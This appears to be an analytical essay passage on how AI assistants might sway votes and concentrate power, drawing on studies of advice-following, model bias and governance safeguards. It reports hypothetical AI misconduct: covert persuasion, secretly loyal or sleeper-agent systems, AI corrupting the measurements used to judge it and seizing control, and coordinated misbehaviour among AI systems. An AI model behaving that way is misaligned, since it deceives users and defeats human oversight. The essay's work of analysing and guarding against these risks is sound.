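People may accept a trusted adviser's recommendation without hearing much of an argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an AI adviser, and then answered again. When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time.

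Voters rarely get clear feedback of this kind. They may regret a choice, but nobody can tell them how the losing candidate would have governed. But they have loyalties and interests that few people have on a question about probability, so they should be harder to influence than these participants.

The evidence on choices with money at stake is mixed. Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either a cautious or a riskier AI-generated recommendation. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. Four fifths of participants changed their portfolios, and almost all of those moved towards the advice, but on average only about halfway.

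That 37 percent measures something different from the third of users who follow the assistant in the worked example, though the two figures are close. An investor can move halfway towards a recommendation, but a voter has to pick one candidate, so someone with a strong preference can become less sure and still vote the same way.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donation decisions did not differ according to whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews research in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice if the system justified it badly.

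It is therefore plausible that a third of the people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation and have no strong view of their own would follow it, but there is no evidence that a third of all users would.

### Shared bias and shared purpose

An AI assistant has a bias if it tends to favour certain answers, and a purpose if it chooses its answers to bring about a particular result. A bias is enough to shift many votes in the same direction, but working control requires votes that someone can rely on from one contest to the next.

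Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, show how bias in language models can create a voting bloc unintentionally. They invented 100 American voters and had four models vote on policy proposals on their behalf. When the models predicted how each voter would vote, support for more immigration averaged 59 percent. When the models judged what would serve each voter's long-term interests, support rose to 92 percent. On contested issues generally, the second method brought the votes closer to the models' default positions, with agreement rising from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

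Such a bias could change the result of a referendum on immigration, but it would not give anyone control of a government. The same models might help a party on one issue and hurt it on the next, and no one could redirect the votes if the party changed its policy. But a company that learns what a popular assistant favours, as Hall expects companies to do, could use the bias for its own purposes.

An assistant that serves each user's aims well is less likely to create a bloc, because its advice will mostly reproduce the disagreements its users already have. Claude's recommendation in Los Angeles, for example, depended on what the voter had said she wanted, and a supporter of the Republican candidate would presumably have received a different answer.

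Many copies of an assistant could acquire one purpose in at least three ways. One is that the company that runs it could give them all the same instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues use this episode to illustrate the danger. A single fault or change can evidently reach many conversations at once, but this one was easy to spot.

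Someone could instead give an AI system what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing another person's interests. As evidence that this is possible, Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them.

Christiano worries that AI systems could come to share a purpose that no person intended. If developers train all their best systems in similar ways, the systems may share the same flaw, such as a willingness to corrupt the measurements people use to judge them. Each would then have a reason to seize control once an attempt could succeed. Christiano called such outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. His argument gives much more reason to expect a common purpose among systems that already do much of society's work than among assistants that can only recommend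 how to vote.

### Revolt and rival systems

People sometimes notice when an assistant is trying to influence them. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants with the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were only about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and people used the chatbot about as much as before, so their suspicion did not amount to collective resistance. But covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. If they published what they found, thousands of users would not need to investigate for themselves.

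Publicity could then quickly defeat a small bloc. In the worked example, the assistant loses if just over one follower in twenty is angry enough to vote for the other side. Standard Oil of Indiana's shareholders were scattered too, but most voted in 1929 once the newspapers took an interest.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario that shows how this defence could fail. An AI company wants to merge with a rival, and citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger. The two companies make most of these advisers, which argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. People can then no longer find out that they share a complaint.

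Rival AI systems may be a better defence than revolt because they do not depend on people organising. But they help only if their biases differ, because assistants with the same bias add to each other's votes.

Christiano makes a similar point about AI systems that act on their own. If one misbehaves, others can oppose it or alert people, so misbehaving is a losing strategy. If all the systems have the same flaw, two situations are stable, as in a revolt or a coup. Either each system cooperates with people because it expects the others to stop it if it misbehaves, or each misbehaves because it expects the others to do the same. A war or another shock could push the systems from the first situation to the second. The human opponents of a bloc face the same problem, because each has more reason to resist when others seem likely to.

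### Whether concentrated power is easier to capture

Dispersion lowers the share of people an AI system has to influence but usually raises the number of people. Suppose a committee of nine decides the question in the worked example. Each member has a 10 percent chance of following the assistant and otherwise a 45 percent chance of supporting its side. The assistant raises its side's chance of a majority from about 38 percent to about 51 percent. Among a million voters who decide independently, the same assistant would raise that chance from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

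In the electorate, however, a tenth of the voters means 100,000 people. Anyone who can win over five particular people controls the committee.

The number of people used to matter more because reaching them was expensive. Rockefeller had to write to some 58,000 stockholders. A popular AI assistant already talks to its users, so advising one more costs almost nothing. Reaching five directors may be harder, unless the assistant prepares their briefings.

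Forethought argues that concentrated institutions pose the greater danger, because AI could replace people as well as persuade them. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader do this work, the leader no longer needs those people's consent. The leader of an AI company could also build secretly loyal systems, or reserve the most capable ones for a small group.

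These scenarios involve AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and some require the systems to have important roles in armies or governments. Those who seize power are usually human. Seizing power differs from winning a vote, but it resembles working control in that a small, organised force can win because the larger one does not act together. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they kept other forces from intervening.

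80,000 Hours shares the concern but gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Many companies might develop equally capable systems, competition might make these available to ordinary people, and AI might make direct democracy easier. If so, replacing a leader's subordinates with AI would be less decisive, since opponents would have capable systems too.

A large company is exposed in both ways. Its shareholders are scattered, so a modest bloc may be able to choose the board. The board is also small, so one adviser that a few directors rely on may determine what the company does.

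### Vetoes and supermajorities

As at Tesla, a supermajority rule helps a large minority prevent change, but it also makes it harder for that minority to make changes itself. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and 45 percent of the other voters support it, a bloc needs about 39 percent of all votes to pass it, compared with about 9 percent under majority rule. If three quarters of the other voters want a reform that the bloc opposes, the bloc needs a third of all votes to stop it under majority rule, but only about 11 percent if the reform needs two thirds.

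Such rules therefore protect an institution against an AI system that wants something new, but they also protect whatever influence the system already has.

Requiring approval at several separate stages, such as two legislative chambers and a president's signature, offers a different kind of protection. If a bloc has an 80 percent chance of winning at each of three independent stages, it wins at all three about half the time. But if the people at every stage rely on the same assistant, their decisions may be correlated, and the bloc's chance of winning at all three could be as high as 80 percent. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The same precaution would help keep stages of approval independent.

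### Losing influence without a bloc

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for how people could lose influence even if no AI system directed a bloc of votes or tried to gain power. Companies and governments replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. As these institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens' work and has less incentive to represent them.

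Citizens might still vote as they wished, with no assistant misleading them, but their votes would affect less of what happened. The argument for a bloc depends on an institution continuing to act on people's combined choices, which is why capturing some of those choices would be worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will continue to do so. Their argument could be right even if assistants never share a purpose, and one assistant winning an election would not prove it.

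Competition between assistants helps against a bloc, because rival assistants may cancel out each other's votes. But competition between companies is part of the cause of gradual disempowerment, because companies that keep people in charge may lose business to those that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop the process because each part of it strengthens the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People might also grow richer for a while and see little reason to object. This chain of causes is plausible, but it includes no threshold at which people would lose influence. One sign to watch is labour's share of American GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent for over a century. A steep, lasting fall would support their argument more strongly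 than the result of any single election.

### Whether the next vote could undo it

Someone who loses an ordinary election can try again at the next one. If the assistant in the worked example had lost all its followers by then, and they voted like everyone else, its side would fall back to 45 percent and lose. Company elections are usually a year apart, and the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months.

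Reliance on an adviser does not have to fade in the same way. People who ask the same assistant before every vote get new advice each time, much as shareholders who sign up for a standing instruction keep voting with the board until they cancel it. Whether they stop then depends on whether they learn of a reason to.

The winners may also change the rules first. Suppose the assistant's side uses its 50.5 percent to pass a rule that future changes need two thirds of the votes. Even if every follower then deserts the assistant, its opponents have only 55 percent, which would have easily won the original election but can't repeal the rule. Some decisions can't be reversed by any later vote, such as the sale of a company that its new owner has broken up.

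The other routes to power could be even harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could become effectively irreversible because people would have lost the economic and political means to resist. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might change society so quickly that elections every few years would have little effect. Forethought expects that the leader of a successful AI-enabled coup could replace even close allies with AI systems and stay in power indefinitely. By contrast, Rockefeller could remove Stewart because the company still had to hold its annual meeting.
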